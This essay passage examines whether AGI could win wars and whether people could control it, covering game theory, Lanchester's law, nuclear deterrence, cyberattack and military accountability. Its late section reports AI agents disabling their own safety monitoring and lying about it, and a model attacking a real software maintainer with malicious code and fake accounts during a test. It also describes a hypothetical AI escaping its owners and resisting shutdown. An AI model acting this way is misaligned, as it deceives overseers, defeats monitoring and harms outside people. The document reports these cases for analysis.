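Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of its battles. Weisiger bases this on the idea from game theory that opponents in a fierce contest learn to be unpredictable by using mixed strategies, choosing between their options at random with set probabilities.

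Suppose an attacker can strike either a bridge or a fuel depot, and the defender has one air-defence battery that can protect only one of them. The attack succeeds if it hits the unguarded site. A defender who always guards the bridge will lose the depot. But if the defender tosses a coin every night, the attacker has nothing to predict:

Chance of success = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½

If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker has the same chance of success at either site, so a superintelligence would do no better than a person who also tossed a coin.

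This still holds if one site matters more. If the bridge is worth three points and the depot one, the defender should guard the bridge three nights in four. Attacking the bridge then earns 3 × ¼ = ¾ of a point on average, and attacking the depot earns 1 × ¾ = ¾, so the attacker gains nothing by thinking harder about which to choose.

Intelligence can still help in other ways. People are bad at behaving randomly. If an officer guards the bridge on 60 per cent of nights, an attacker who notices can hit the depot and succeed 60 per cent of the time. An attacker who can read the defender's orders succeeds every time. The attacker can also look for more targets, and with ten equally valuable sites and one battery to defend them, the chance of success rises to 90 per cent. The game therefore limits an AGI that plans within the existing options much more than one that invents new options. However,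 a defender with a good AI system could look for the same weak points and protect them first.

Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come and sent its tanks through the forests of the Ardennes. If French and British generals had recognised the deception sooner and moved their forces, they might have cut off and surrounded the attackers. An AGI might have identified this plan as Germany's best option, but the plan would still have been risky.

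A system that outperforms people on average may have blind spots that an enemy can find. In 2023 an amateur player of the board game Go won 14 out of 15 games against a program far stronger than any human professional, using a strategy that another computer program had discovered. A military AGI would be most exposed to such surprises when it was new, because its owners would have had the least time to find its weaknesses.

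AGI would also act faster than people. Weisiger accepts that drone swarms moving at superhuman speed could overwhelm local defences, but expects the enemy to adapt. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to the growing use of drones with more jamming equipment and protective nets. Armies also disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time. In Weisiger's words, "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". A machine could find the way through with the fewest deaths, but thousands of people might still die.

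The argument is strongest when both sides adapt at similar speeds. In Ukraine, each side has capable engineers and can study the other's captured drones. If one side's AGI designed an effective new weapon every week and the other side needed three months to counter each one, the slower side would fall further behind, however sensibly it behaved. Weisiger does not say how fast an AGI could invent weapons. The faster side would also have to manufacture each design and get it to the front, which might take longer than the enemy needed to respond.

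### Why numbers count

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Burdette and six RAND colleagues (2026), divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Two of the seven, Frelinger and Mueller, also wrote the AGI Rideout strategy. The study's best-known example, as described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, has 300 superb autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as an enemy aircraft, losing to 950 simpler ones.

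The result comes from a model of combat that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Let x and y be the numbers of aircraft on the two sides. Each x aircraft destroys enemies at the rate a, and each y aircraft at the rate b. The more attackers a side faces, the faster it loses aircraft:

dx/dt = −b × y

dy/dt = −a × x

Dividing one equation by the other removes time:

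dx/dy = (b × y) / (a × x), so a × x dx = b × y dy

Integrating both sides shows that one quantity never changes during the battle:

a × x² − b × y² = constant

If the constant is positive, the x side still has aircraft when y reaches zero, so it wins. If it is negative, the y side wins. Each side's fighting strength is therefore the lethality of each of its aircraft multiplied by the square of their number. Doubling each aircraft's lethality doubles the force's strength, while doubling the number of aircraft quadruples it.

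In the RAND example, a is 9 and b is 1:

- The better aircraft have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000.
- The simpler aircraft have a strength of 1 × 950² = 902,500.
- The difference is 92,500, so when the last of the better aircraft is gone, √92,500 ≈ 304 of the simpler ones are left.

The simpler side loses 646 aircraft to destroy 300, or about 2.2 for each one. The better aircraft would achieve nine kills for each loss only if the sides were equal in number, but here each has more than three enemies shooting at it from the start.

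The RAND team took the ninefold edge from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. The square root of nine is three, so in the model slightly more than three Mustangs per jet are enough to win. According to ScienceBlog, the team thinks nine to one is probably about the largest edge in quality a country can get against a sophisticated opponent.

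Robots make the larger force cheaper. An autonomous aircraft needs no pilot training, cockpit or ejection seat, and an army can store it for years like a missile. The team estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. If the 300 better aircraft each cost as much as a J-20 and the 950 simpler ones each cost as much as the robotic fighter, the larger force would cost about two-thirds as much as the smaller one.

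However, the model relies on strong assumptions. Every aircraft can see and attack any enemy throughout the battle, and all of them fight at once. No aircraft retreat, no reinforcements arrive, and chance has no effect. Small changes to these assumptions can reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Outcome in the model |
|---|---|
| None | The simpler aircraft win, with 304 left |
| The better side has 317 aircraft instead of 300 | The better aircraft win, with about 15 left |
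| The better side meets the simpler force in two halves of 475, one after the other | The better aircraft win, with about 200 left |
| The aircraft fight only one-to-one duels | The better aircraft win, with about 194 left |

A brilliant commander could help most in the two-halves case. The 300 aircraft defeat 475 enemies, losing about 45 of their own, and then defeat the other 475. An AGI might be able to arrange this by luring half of the enemy force away, though the enemy would have strong reason to stay together.

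In duels, doubling the number of aircraft only doubles a force's power, rather than quadrupling it, because the extra aircraft have to wait their turn. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, from the US Army War College, describes this as the older rule of combat. Real air combat may be closer to this rule than the RAND example suggests, so although the example is evidence that numbers can beat quality, it is weaker evidence that they will. Losses in the Battle of Britain, the Pacific War and the Korean War did not follow the square law, partly because fighters seldom all meet at once.

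The study also provides little evidence about intelligence itself, because both forces are autonomous and differ mainly in the quality of their aircraft. A superhuman planner would know Lanchester's equations and could order 950 cheap drones too. The study weakens the idea that an AGI would win by designing one perfect fighter, but not the idea that it would win by choosing the right mix of forces.

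An AGI could gain even more by increasing production. If it made factories ten times as productive, and its army sent ten times as many aircraft into the same battle, Lanchester's law would make that army a hundred times as strong. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But factories need metal, chips and electricity, and the enemy can bomb them. Weisiger expects even an army with AGI to lose equipment so quickly that resupply would limit what it could do.

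### What a machine cannot see

A planner also needs to know where the enemy is. AI can combine satellite images, radar returns and intercepted messages much faster than human analysts. The RAND team thinks uncertainty on the battlefield could still increase, because AI can also help forces to hide.

A 2019 essay in War on the Rocks described such systems as "fog of war machines" that would automate the planning of deception. They might coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements to support a single false story. Famous deceptions, such as the imaginary armies that helped conceal the plans for D-Day, often depended on a few talented amateurs. A machine could run a deception continuously and adjust it as the enemy reacted.

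The RAND team also argues that finding might stay difficult for a mathematical reason, because combining sensor data is "NP-hard". Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most mathematicians believe none exists. Suppose three sensors each detect ten objects, and a computer has to work out which detections belong together. It can match the first two lists in 3,628,800 ways, and for each of these it can match the third list in as many ways, which makes about 13 trillion combinations. With 20 objects, the number has 37 digits. An enemy can make the problem much larger by adding decoys.

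This limit applies to the hardest cases and to perfect answers, so it is weaker than it sounds. Planning the shortest route for a delivery van is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies find good routes every day. A computer does not have to examine every combination if most are obviously wrong, and an army can usually act on an answer that is nearly right. The theorem shows that hard cases exist, but an enemy would still have to create one to benefit from it.

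Missing information is a more serious limit. Suppose a country has ten real missile launchers among ninety decoys, and no sensor can tell them apart. An attacker that can hit 50 of the 100 objects will destroy five real launchers on average. The chance of destroying all ten is about one in 1,700, and better reasoning alone will not improve it. An AGI would need to find a difference between the real launchers and the decoys, perhaps through a new kind of sensor, while the defender's engineers or AI tried to remove that difference.

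Hendrycks and colleagues list a fog-of-war machine among their possible superweapons, so they think deception could give a country an advantage over its rivals. The RAND researchers suggest that weaker countries could benefit too, because cheap decoys can keep a much richer opponent uncertain. They also expect missing information to preserve mission command, since local units know things that headquarters does not.

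### From battles to political aims

A country can win most of its battles and still not get what it went to war for. Weisiger points out that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq, but not for lack of military power. Superhuman propaganda might not solve the problem either. Weisiger doubts that any message could make people act against their core interests, and expects them to resist more strongly if they suspected that an enemy's AGI had produced what they were reading.

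The war on Iran, in which Maven sped up targeting, tested a modest version of the claim. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the war showed AI to be "at the heart of American warfighting". But Arquilla (2026) judges in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed again, even with AI's help.

If Arquilla is right, faster targeting did not make up for a strategy that could not achieve its aim. This is evidence that speed alone does not bring victory, but only weak evidence about AGI, because commanders used the software mainly to find targets. A system with better strategic judgement than its owners might have recommended a different plan or advised against going to war, though they might have ignored the advice.

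### Defeating nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons are the greatest obstacle to a decisive advantage over a major power. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out two conditions for a superintelligence to provide such an advantage. It would have to bring a very sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could copy or sabotage a gradual improvement. It would also have to destroy a nuclear rival's ability to make a credible threat of retaliation.

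That ability depends on a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack. Submarines are hard to find, and mobile launchers can move between hiding places. As long as enough of these weapons survive, a country that has lost every conventional battle can still destroy its enemy's cities.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention two other ways AI might remove this threat, besides sensors that reveal every submarine and defences that stop every missile. It might locate every mobile launcher, or deceive the enemy's leaders so thoroughly that they did not understand what was happening until it was too late.

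The attacker would need a very high success rate. Suppose it relies on missile defence alone to stop a country's 200 warheads. If the defence has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, its chance of stopping them all is only about 13 per cent (0.99²⁰⁰). To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, it would need a 99.95 per cent chance of stopping each one.

Combining several methods would make the task easier. If a surprise attack destroyed 95 per cent of the warheads, only ten would be left, and a defence with a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one would have about a 60 per cent chance of stopping all ten (0.95¹⁰). That leaves about a 40 per cent chance of at least one nuclear explosion. The calculation assumes that each interception is independent. In practice, a single flaw in the defence could let many warheads through at once, and the attacker could never test the whole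 plan beforehand.

Weisiger therefore finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting such an attack. He argues that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and that a single hit could do too much damage. The American Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s supports his view. Hendrycks and colleagues note that it aimed to make nuclear missiles obsolete and failed despite heavy spending.

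Others expect AI to change these conditions. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could upset the balance that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, accepts that nuclear weapons would protect a country for a while. It argues that the country would have to use that time to make its forces harder to destroy, and could not do so fast enough without AI similar in quality to its rival's.

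The disagreement is partly about time. Weisiger's view is convincing for the first months after a breakthrough, when the leader would have new designs but few new submarines, sensors or interceptors. The opposing view is stronger if the lead lasts ten years and factories turn the designs into equipment. But then the leap would no longer be sudden, and Katzke and Futerman's other condition would fail unless the rival did nothing in the meantime.

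A rival would probably respond, for example by building more warheads and decoys or trying to stop the AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to sabotage any project that threatens to give one state a monopoly on power, and call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". Governments have considered more violent measures before, as when the United States discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Katzke and Futerman conclude that anyone who believes AI would give one state a decisive advantage must also expect rivals to risk a war to prevent it.

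A threat to second-strike forces could be dangerous even if it failed. Horowitz (2026) finds that nuclear states are less likely to use AI in risky ways when they are confident that their weapons would survive an attack. A government without that confidence might automate more of its response, so that a false alarm could escalate at machine speed. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued in an interview with Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI's effect on nuclear deterrence matters more for global security than its benefits to economies or conventional forces.

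### Cyberattack as the strongest candidate

A cyberweapon depends less on slow physical steps than any of the other proposed wonder weapons. It needs no shipyard or proving ground, and once it works, its owner can copy it at almost no cost. AI can also practise in computer networks that closely resemble the real ones. Weisiger, who is sceptical about the other routes, calls cyberattack the most plausible way for an AGI to outperform people by a wide margin.

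Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writes that governments have long described cyberweapons as strategic but have almost always used them for limited, tactical purposes. He gives three reasons: attackers cannot confidently predict the effects of an operation, secrecy rules hinder them, and they have too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He considers the shortage of experts the main obstacle to date and expects AI to ease it more than the other two.

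Recent tests suggest that the shortage is already easing. In an earlier RAND study, people who had help from AI did not do significantly better at offensive cyber tasks, and they almost never solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that the AI of April 2026 made such capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special training. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. (The NCSC is the country's National Cyber Security Centre.)

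However, more experts would not make an attack's effects easy to predict. A country planning a splendid first cyber strike would have to disable all of the enemy's important cyber forces at the same moment, without rehearsing on the real systems. This is much harder than spying, where one way in may be enough. Even if the strike succeeded, the victim would still have its nuclear missiles, because the strike in Mitre's example prevents only retaliation by computer.

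To remove the nuclear threat as well, the attacker would have to reach the systems that control those missiles. Militaries keep their most critical computers disconnected from outside networks, a protection known as an "air gap". Weisiger says an AGI would have no reliable way around this. The Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap to reach equipment at an Iranian nuclear site, but a plan to disarm a nuclear power would need a method that worked every time.

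It is also unclear whether AI will favour attackers in the long run. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, then considered how AI might affect each. For example, attackers can choose when and whom to strike, but defenders design their own networks and can watch what happens in them. Lohn concludes that the subject is too varied for a single answer.

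The RAND team is more hopeful about defence, because AI could help programmers write code with fewer weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that much infrastructure runs on old software that nobody has repaired for years or even decades. Both could be right at different times. Attackers would gain most just after a breakthrough, when their AI could find old weaknesses faster than defenders could fix them.

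An episode in late 2026 shows what such a breakthrough might look like. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that discoveries by AI companies affected cryptography now in use. Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve without a key, so a faster way to solve them can expose whatever they protect. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), Britain's cyber agency confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid.

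In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and have always existed. The companies promptly reported them to the US government and said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

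This is the closest known case to the early stage of a wonder weapon. General-purpose models found something that cryptographers had missed, and a government that kept such a discovery secret might have read a rival's messages for years. Codebreakers gave Britain a similar advantage in the Second World War, although armies still had to fight.

The case also shows why such an advantage may not last. Two companies made the discoveries independently within months, so a third developer, perhaps in another country, might soon do the same. A remedy was also available, because newer "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics and do not have the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

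The public statements do not identify the affected algorithms or say how much work an attack would take, so outsiders cannot tell how large the military advantage would have been. American officials disagreed about the urgency, and Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, contrasts the government's assurance that there was no immediate threat with the NSA's more urgent advice. The value of the weaknesses to an attacker will depend partly on how fast everyone else changes their systems. Power stations, ships and satellites often keep the same equipment for decades, and new standards will not protect messages that an enemy has already recorded.

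## Whether people could command it and answer for it

A country whose AGI could win wars would still need it to follow orders. The word "weapon" makes this easy to overlook, because the person who fires a weapon such as a rifle decides what it does. An AGI would be more like a subordinate, since it would interpret its orders, choose how to carry them out and perhaps refuse some.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (Crootof, 2018) explains that the laws of war regulate the design of weapons, because weapons are inherently lawful or unlawful, but rely on training and the threat of punishment for soldiers, who can act lawfully or unlawfully. Whether a machine is legal can depend on whether it is classed as a weapon or a soldier. A machine that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may be a lawful weapon if its users fire it only where there are no civilians, but a soldier with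 the same failing would be unfit to fight.

### A missile, a dog and an officer

A guided missile steers itself towards a target its crew has chosen. It can miss or break down, but it cannot disobey, because it does not understand orders. If it hits the wrong building, investigators ask who aimed it and whether it was faulty.

A war dog acts for itself, and what it learns may differ from what its trainers want. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. The trainers practised with Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, while the German ones ran on petrol. In battle, some dogs therefore ran to the Soviet tanks, which smelled familiar. Handlers reduce such risks by training dogs for a long time and giving them only a few jobs.

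A human officer understands the purpose of an order, decides how to achieve it and has a duty to refuse one that is plainly criminal. Afterwards, a court can ask the officer to explain their actions and can punish them for any crime.

| | Guided missile | War dog | Human officer | Weaponised AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the purpose of an order | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can refuse | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
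| Owner can rewrite or copy it | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A court can punish it | No | No | Yes | Doubtful |

Crootof considers animals in many ways the best analogy for autonomous weapons, but finds almost no law on animals that could be applied to such weapons. The treaties on the conduct of war mention animals only to ban booby traps attached to them. The analogy also fits an AGI less well than it fits a Harpy drone, because an AGI, unlike an animal, could be taught the Geneva Conventions.

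An AGI would be closest to the officer, but Crootof warns that comparing machines with soldiers exaggerates their independence. Engineers can rewrite a machine's software, and its users can set it to require approval for each attack. Hackers might take complete control of it, which an enemy cannot do to an officer through bribery or deception.

Armies might want an AGI to be able to refuse orders, because one that never refused would commit a massacre if anyone with access ordered it to. But an AGI that could refuse would have to judge for itself which orders were wrong, and it might reject a lawful order in the middle of a battle.

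### An independent actor

Mitre, the RAND researcher who warned senators about wonder weapons, also told them that an AGI might have enough autonomy and agency to count as an independent actor in world politics. He gave the example of a system with advanced programming skills that escapes its owners' computers and acts through the internet. If its aims differed from theirs, it could do unintended harm. In the extreme case, its goals would give it a reason to resist being switched off.

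This goes well beyond refusal, because an independent actor would have plans of its own, whereas an officer who refuses an order can be replaced and the army's plans continue. Other governments would also find it hard to respond to an attack, because the victim would have to work out whether the system's owner had ordered it, and the owner would probably deny it either way. Mitre presents all this as a possibility and does not estimate how likely it is.

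### In, on and off the loop

Armies try to keep control of machines by requiring a person to approve each action ("in the loop") or at least having one who can stop the machine ("on the loop"). The difference matters most when the operator is distracted or the radio fails, because a machine that needs approval then does nothing, while one that only needs supervision goes ahead.

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) predicted that armies would take people out of the loop for three reasons. Some kinds of combat, especially in the air, would come to require decisions faster than a person can make them. The radio link to the operator would be an obvious target for jamming. Once one country had weapons that worked without supervision, its rivals would have a powerful incentive to copy them.

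The faster a system proposes actions, the more officers are needed to check them properly. Suppose a system proposes 600 actions an hour and an officer needs two minutes to check each one. Each hour's proposals would take 1,200 minutes to check, which would require 20 officers. If only five were available, they could spend an average of 30 seconds on each proposal.

Generality also makes a system harder to supervise. Someone who supervises a Phalanx gun all day learns what a normal interception looks like. A general system might propose a new fuel route, a payment to a militia and an intrusion into a telephone network in a single morning, and no officer is an expert in all three. Specialists could check one proposal each, but this would take longer, and they might not notice that the militia controls the fuel route. Even with plenty of time, the person approving the proposals might not understand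 them.

A person can therefore be in the loop in name only. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons for friends and enemies. The pilot makes the final decision to fire, but depends on the computer to identify the target.

Generality also has advantages for supervision. A general system could explain its proposals in plain language and point out the few that most needed attention, though its supervisors would depend on it to choose the right ones. A second AI system could check the first, which would help as long as the two didn't share weaknesses. Time pressure is also much weaker in planning and invention, where people can often spend days on a proposal.

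Zweibelson argues that keeping a person in the loop assumes that people have better judgement than the machine, an assumption that a superior general AI would undermine. But requiring a person's approval also makes someone with legal authority responsible for the decision, which would be a reason to keep the requirement even if the machine had better judgement.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) writes that armies have generally used autonomous weapons where there are no civilians, against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, and often under human supervision. It warns that looser limits on where these weapons are used and what they attack, together with swarms and AI targeting, increase the risk that people will lose control over the use of force.

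### Is mission command a fair model?

If officers cannot approve each of an AGI's actions, they could use mission command, as they do with people, and let the AGI choose the method. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* bases this approach on trust, shared awareness and understanding of the commander's intent.

Suppose a colonel orders a captain to hold a bridge so that refugees can cross before dark. The captain finds the bridge destroyed, but there is a ford a mile upstream. A captain who knows the purpose of the order will move the troops to the ford, even if the radio is dead.

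Matthew Corbett, a US Army officer, proposes a version of this for drones in an essay for the Modern War Institute. Before launch, soldiers would give the drone a list of key tasks. If jamming cut its link to the operator, it would fly to each search area in turn, look for the listed targets and work out their positions. It would then fly back towards the operator until it could report by radio. This would make drones more useful, but Corbett's tasks are specific and closed, and the drone would have no information about why they mattered. In the captain's place, it would search for the bridge and report that it was gone.

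An AGI could understand the purpose of an order, so mission command suits it much better than it suits a drone. It could also repeat the order in its own words before acting, as armies often ask officers to do. Beforehand, it could rehearse with thousands of imaginary orders, more than any captain could.

The comparison is weaker on trust. A colonel trusts a captain partly because they have had the same training and have known each other for years. They also share many unstated assumptions, such as that holding the bridge does not mean shooting refugees who get in the way. Crootof points out that AI systems have often behaved in surprising ways when programmers relied on unstated limits like this. An AGI would probably know the limits, but it might not give them the same weight a person would.

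Copies create another problem. Suppose each of 100 captains has an independent 1 per cent chance of badly misreading an order. On average, one will get it wrong, and the other 99 can limit the damage. If 100 identical copies of an AGI receive the same order and information, they may all misread it. The average number of mistakes is still one, but there is now a 1 per cent chance that all 100 copies make the same mistake.

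Theo Lipsky, a US Army captain, argues in the Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy’s Complaint* that if commanders at every level consult the same model, the army unintentionally centralises its thinking and loses the ingenuity of subordinates that mission command is supposed to use. Junior officers may also trust the model more than their own observations. Lipsky recommends using AI mainly for simple, repetitive tasks and training officers with deliberately unreliable models so that they learn to notice errors.

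Lipsky bases part of this argument on the tendency of present models to make things up, which may become less common. Shared errors could remain a problem even if each model were excellent. An army could reduce them by using several different models, but this would create more work and more disagreements.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

There is now some evidence about whether capable AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most from May or June. One was the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal.

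*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two later cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be a harmless kind of excessive persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July. During a test of hacking skill, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when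 researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

This last finding matters most for mission command, because a system can identify an action as one its commander would forbid and still take it while pursuing the task. The agent kept working on its assigned task, much as an officer ordered to take a village might burn it down to do so.

These cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs. OpenAI's agents carry out a huge number of tasks, and the company can publish only the incidents it notices. The British testers also gave the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. But an army planning to use a model for cyberattack would probably do the same, so the test conditions are still relevant. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario. Their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so it is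 unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real operations.

Congress has asked the Pentagon's AGI committee to look for ways people could override advanced AI. The incidents suggest that an override must work even when the system's account of its actions is false.

### Reviewing a weapon that has no fixed use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews its weapons too.

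The ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons* describes the main steps. Lawyers first look for a specific ban, such as the one on biological weapons. If there is none, they ask whether the weapon's normal or expected use would comply with the general rules, including the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The ICRC adds that a state need not foresee every possible misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon.

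A Phalanx gun is expected to shoot at missiles that approach a ship. An AGI's expected use cannot be stated as simply, because its owners want it for tasks they cannot yet describe. It may also be unclear whether a planning system needs a review, since the treaty does not define "weapon, means or method of warfare". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes a dramatic rise in software that can attack an enemy's computer networks by itself, so lawyers already face this kind of question.

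Testing has the same problem. Crootof writes that testers should try an autonomous weapon in many virtual and real situations and clear it only for circumstances similar enough to those tested. This is fairly easy for a weapon used in outer space, where conditions vary little, but hard for a vehicle that might fight in a desert one month and a city the next.

Suppose a system fails once in every 1,000 tasks. The chance that it passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure is about 5 per cent (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). An army that sees 3,000 successes in a row can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. But this holds only if future tasks come from the same range as the tests, so 3,000 successful supply plans are little evidence of how the system would negotiate a ceasefire.

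A system that learns in the field poses a further problem, because after a few months it may differ from the one the lawyers approved. Crootof suggests short deployments, regular evaluations and resets, or a ban on learning in the field, at least for choosing and attacking targets.

The simplest reply is to certify an AGI for one use at a time. An army might approve a fixed version for planning convoys in one region, then test it again before approving it for another job. This would fit existing law, but the army would lose much of the system's value. Certifying UNIDIR's 18 tasks in five regions would take 90 approvals, and the army might have to repeat them after every major update. The system would also lack approval for any unforeseen problem, such as the mayor's offer to restart the waterworks.

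Reviewing what the system produces preserves more of its generality. Lawyers can review each missile an AGI designs as they would any other missile, and legal advisers can read each campaign plan. Review works well for invention and reasonably well for planning, but it cannot work for a system that controls weapons and acts within seconds. A military could instead limit what the system may do, for example by letting it plan any operation but restricting its own attacks to ships in a certain area.

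A more ambitious proposal is to qualify an AGI as armies qualify officers. Instructors teach lieutenants general rules and trust them to apply those rules in situations they were never tested on. Crootof objects that such training relies on common sense and a basic morality that people acquire by growing up in a society. An AGI would need common sense to count as general, but the British test suggests that knowing a moral rule does not guarantee following it.

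*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) rejects part of the legal worry, arguing that critics misunderstand the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, which falls on combatants and not on their weapons. An officer with a crude weapon can fulfil it by sending the weapon only into areas without civilians. This argument works well for a Harpy but less well for an AGI that chooses the place, the target and the method, because the officer has then left most of the relevant decisions to the machine.

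### Who is responsible?

Sparrow asks us to imagine an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned. It has reasons, for instance that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a person had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
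2. The programmers are not responsible, because an autonomous machine can make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence such a machine but do not determine what it does.
4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so using such machines in war is wrong.

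Sparrow defends the opening premise by appealing to the respect we owe our enemies. If nobody answers for their deaths, he writes, we treat them like vermin. He accepts that accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons that regularly leave nobody responsible.

Sparrow compares programmers with parents, whom we do not blame for what their grown-up children do. Programmers would still be responsible if they had been careless or had hidden a known fault. He also considers the possibility that a future AI could suffer. If it could, we would owe it the concern we owe a human soldier, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would no longer spare anyone.

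The premise about commanders is the most disputed. Sparrow supports it with the example of child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to answer for what they do.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same example. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed. Someone who gives a dangerous tool to an agent not competent to use it is negligent, even if that agent makes the final choice. In the same way, commanders and politicians answer for their decision to deploy an unreliable machine.

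This reply is convincing when the danger is known. After the incidents of 2026, a general who gave a similar agent wide powers over weapons could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen trouble. The reply is less convincing when a system has passed every reasonable test and then does something new.

Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths may be nobody's fault. They compare a weapon with a bridge built to withstand everything except the worst flood in 300 years. If that flood comes, nobody is to blame, provided that the required standard, or "tolerance level", balanced the costs and risks properly. They think the main moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate it accordingly.

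The comparison is harder to apply to an AGI. Engineers can state the weight and temperature that a bridge must withstand because they know what it is for. Nobody can write such a specification for a system whose tasks are not fixed in advance, so it would often be unclear whether the standard covered a failure.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can determine how responsibility is shared. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Consent makes this fairer to that person, but it could become a formality if they had no power to stop the deployment.

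Someone can be morally responsible without being criminally guilty. Crootof explains that a war crime generally requires intent or recklessness, so an officer whose machine unexpectedly destroys a hospital would probably not be guilty of one. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, but this rule assumes subordinates whom a court can punish. Crootof therefore proposes making states liable for the harm their autonomous weapons cause, even if no one was at fault. Victims would at least receive compensation, but this would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to answer for each decision to kill.

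### Keeping the nuclear decision

National leaders may avoid the worst of these problems by refusing to delegate the most important decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. The models in Payne's war games had an authority that no real leader would give them.

Some of the reasons are technical. Nobody has data from a nuclear war on which to train a system, and an enemy might manipulate the information the system received. An army also has little need for AI here, because nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance. Other reasons are legal. The US defence act for the 2025 fiscal year calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch.

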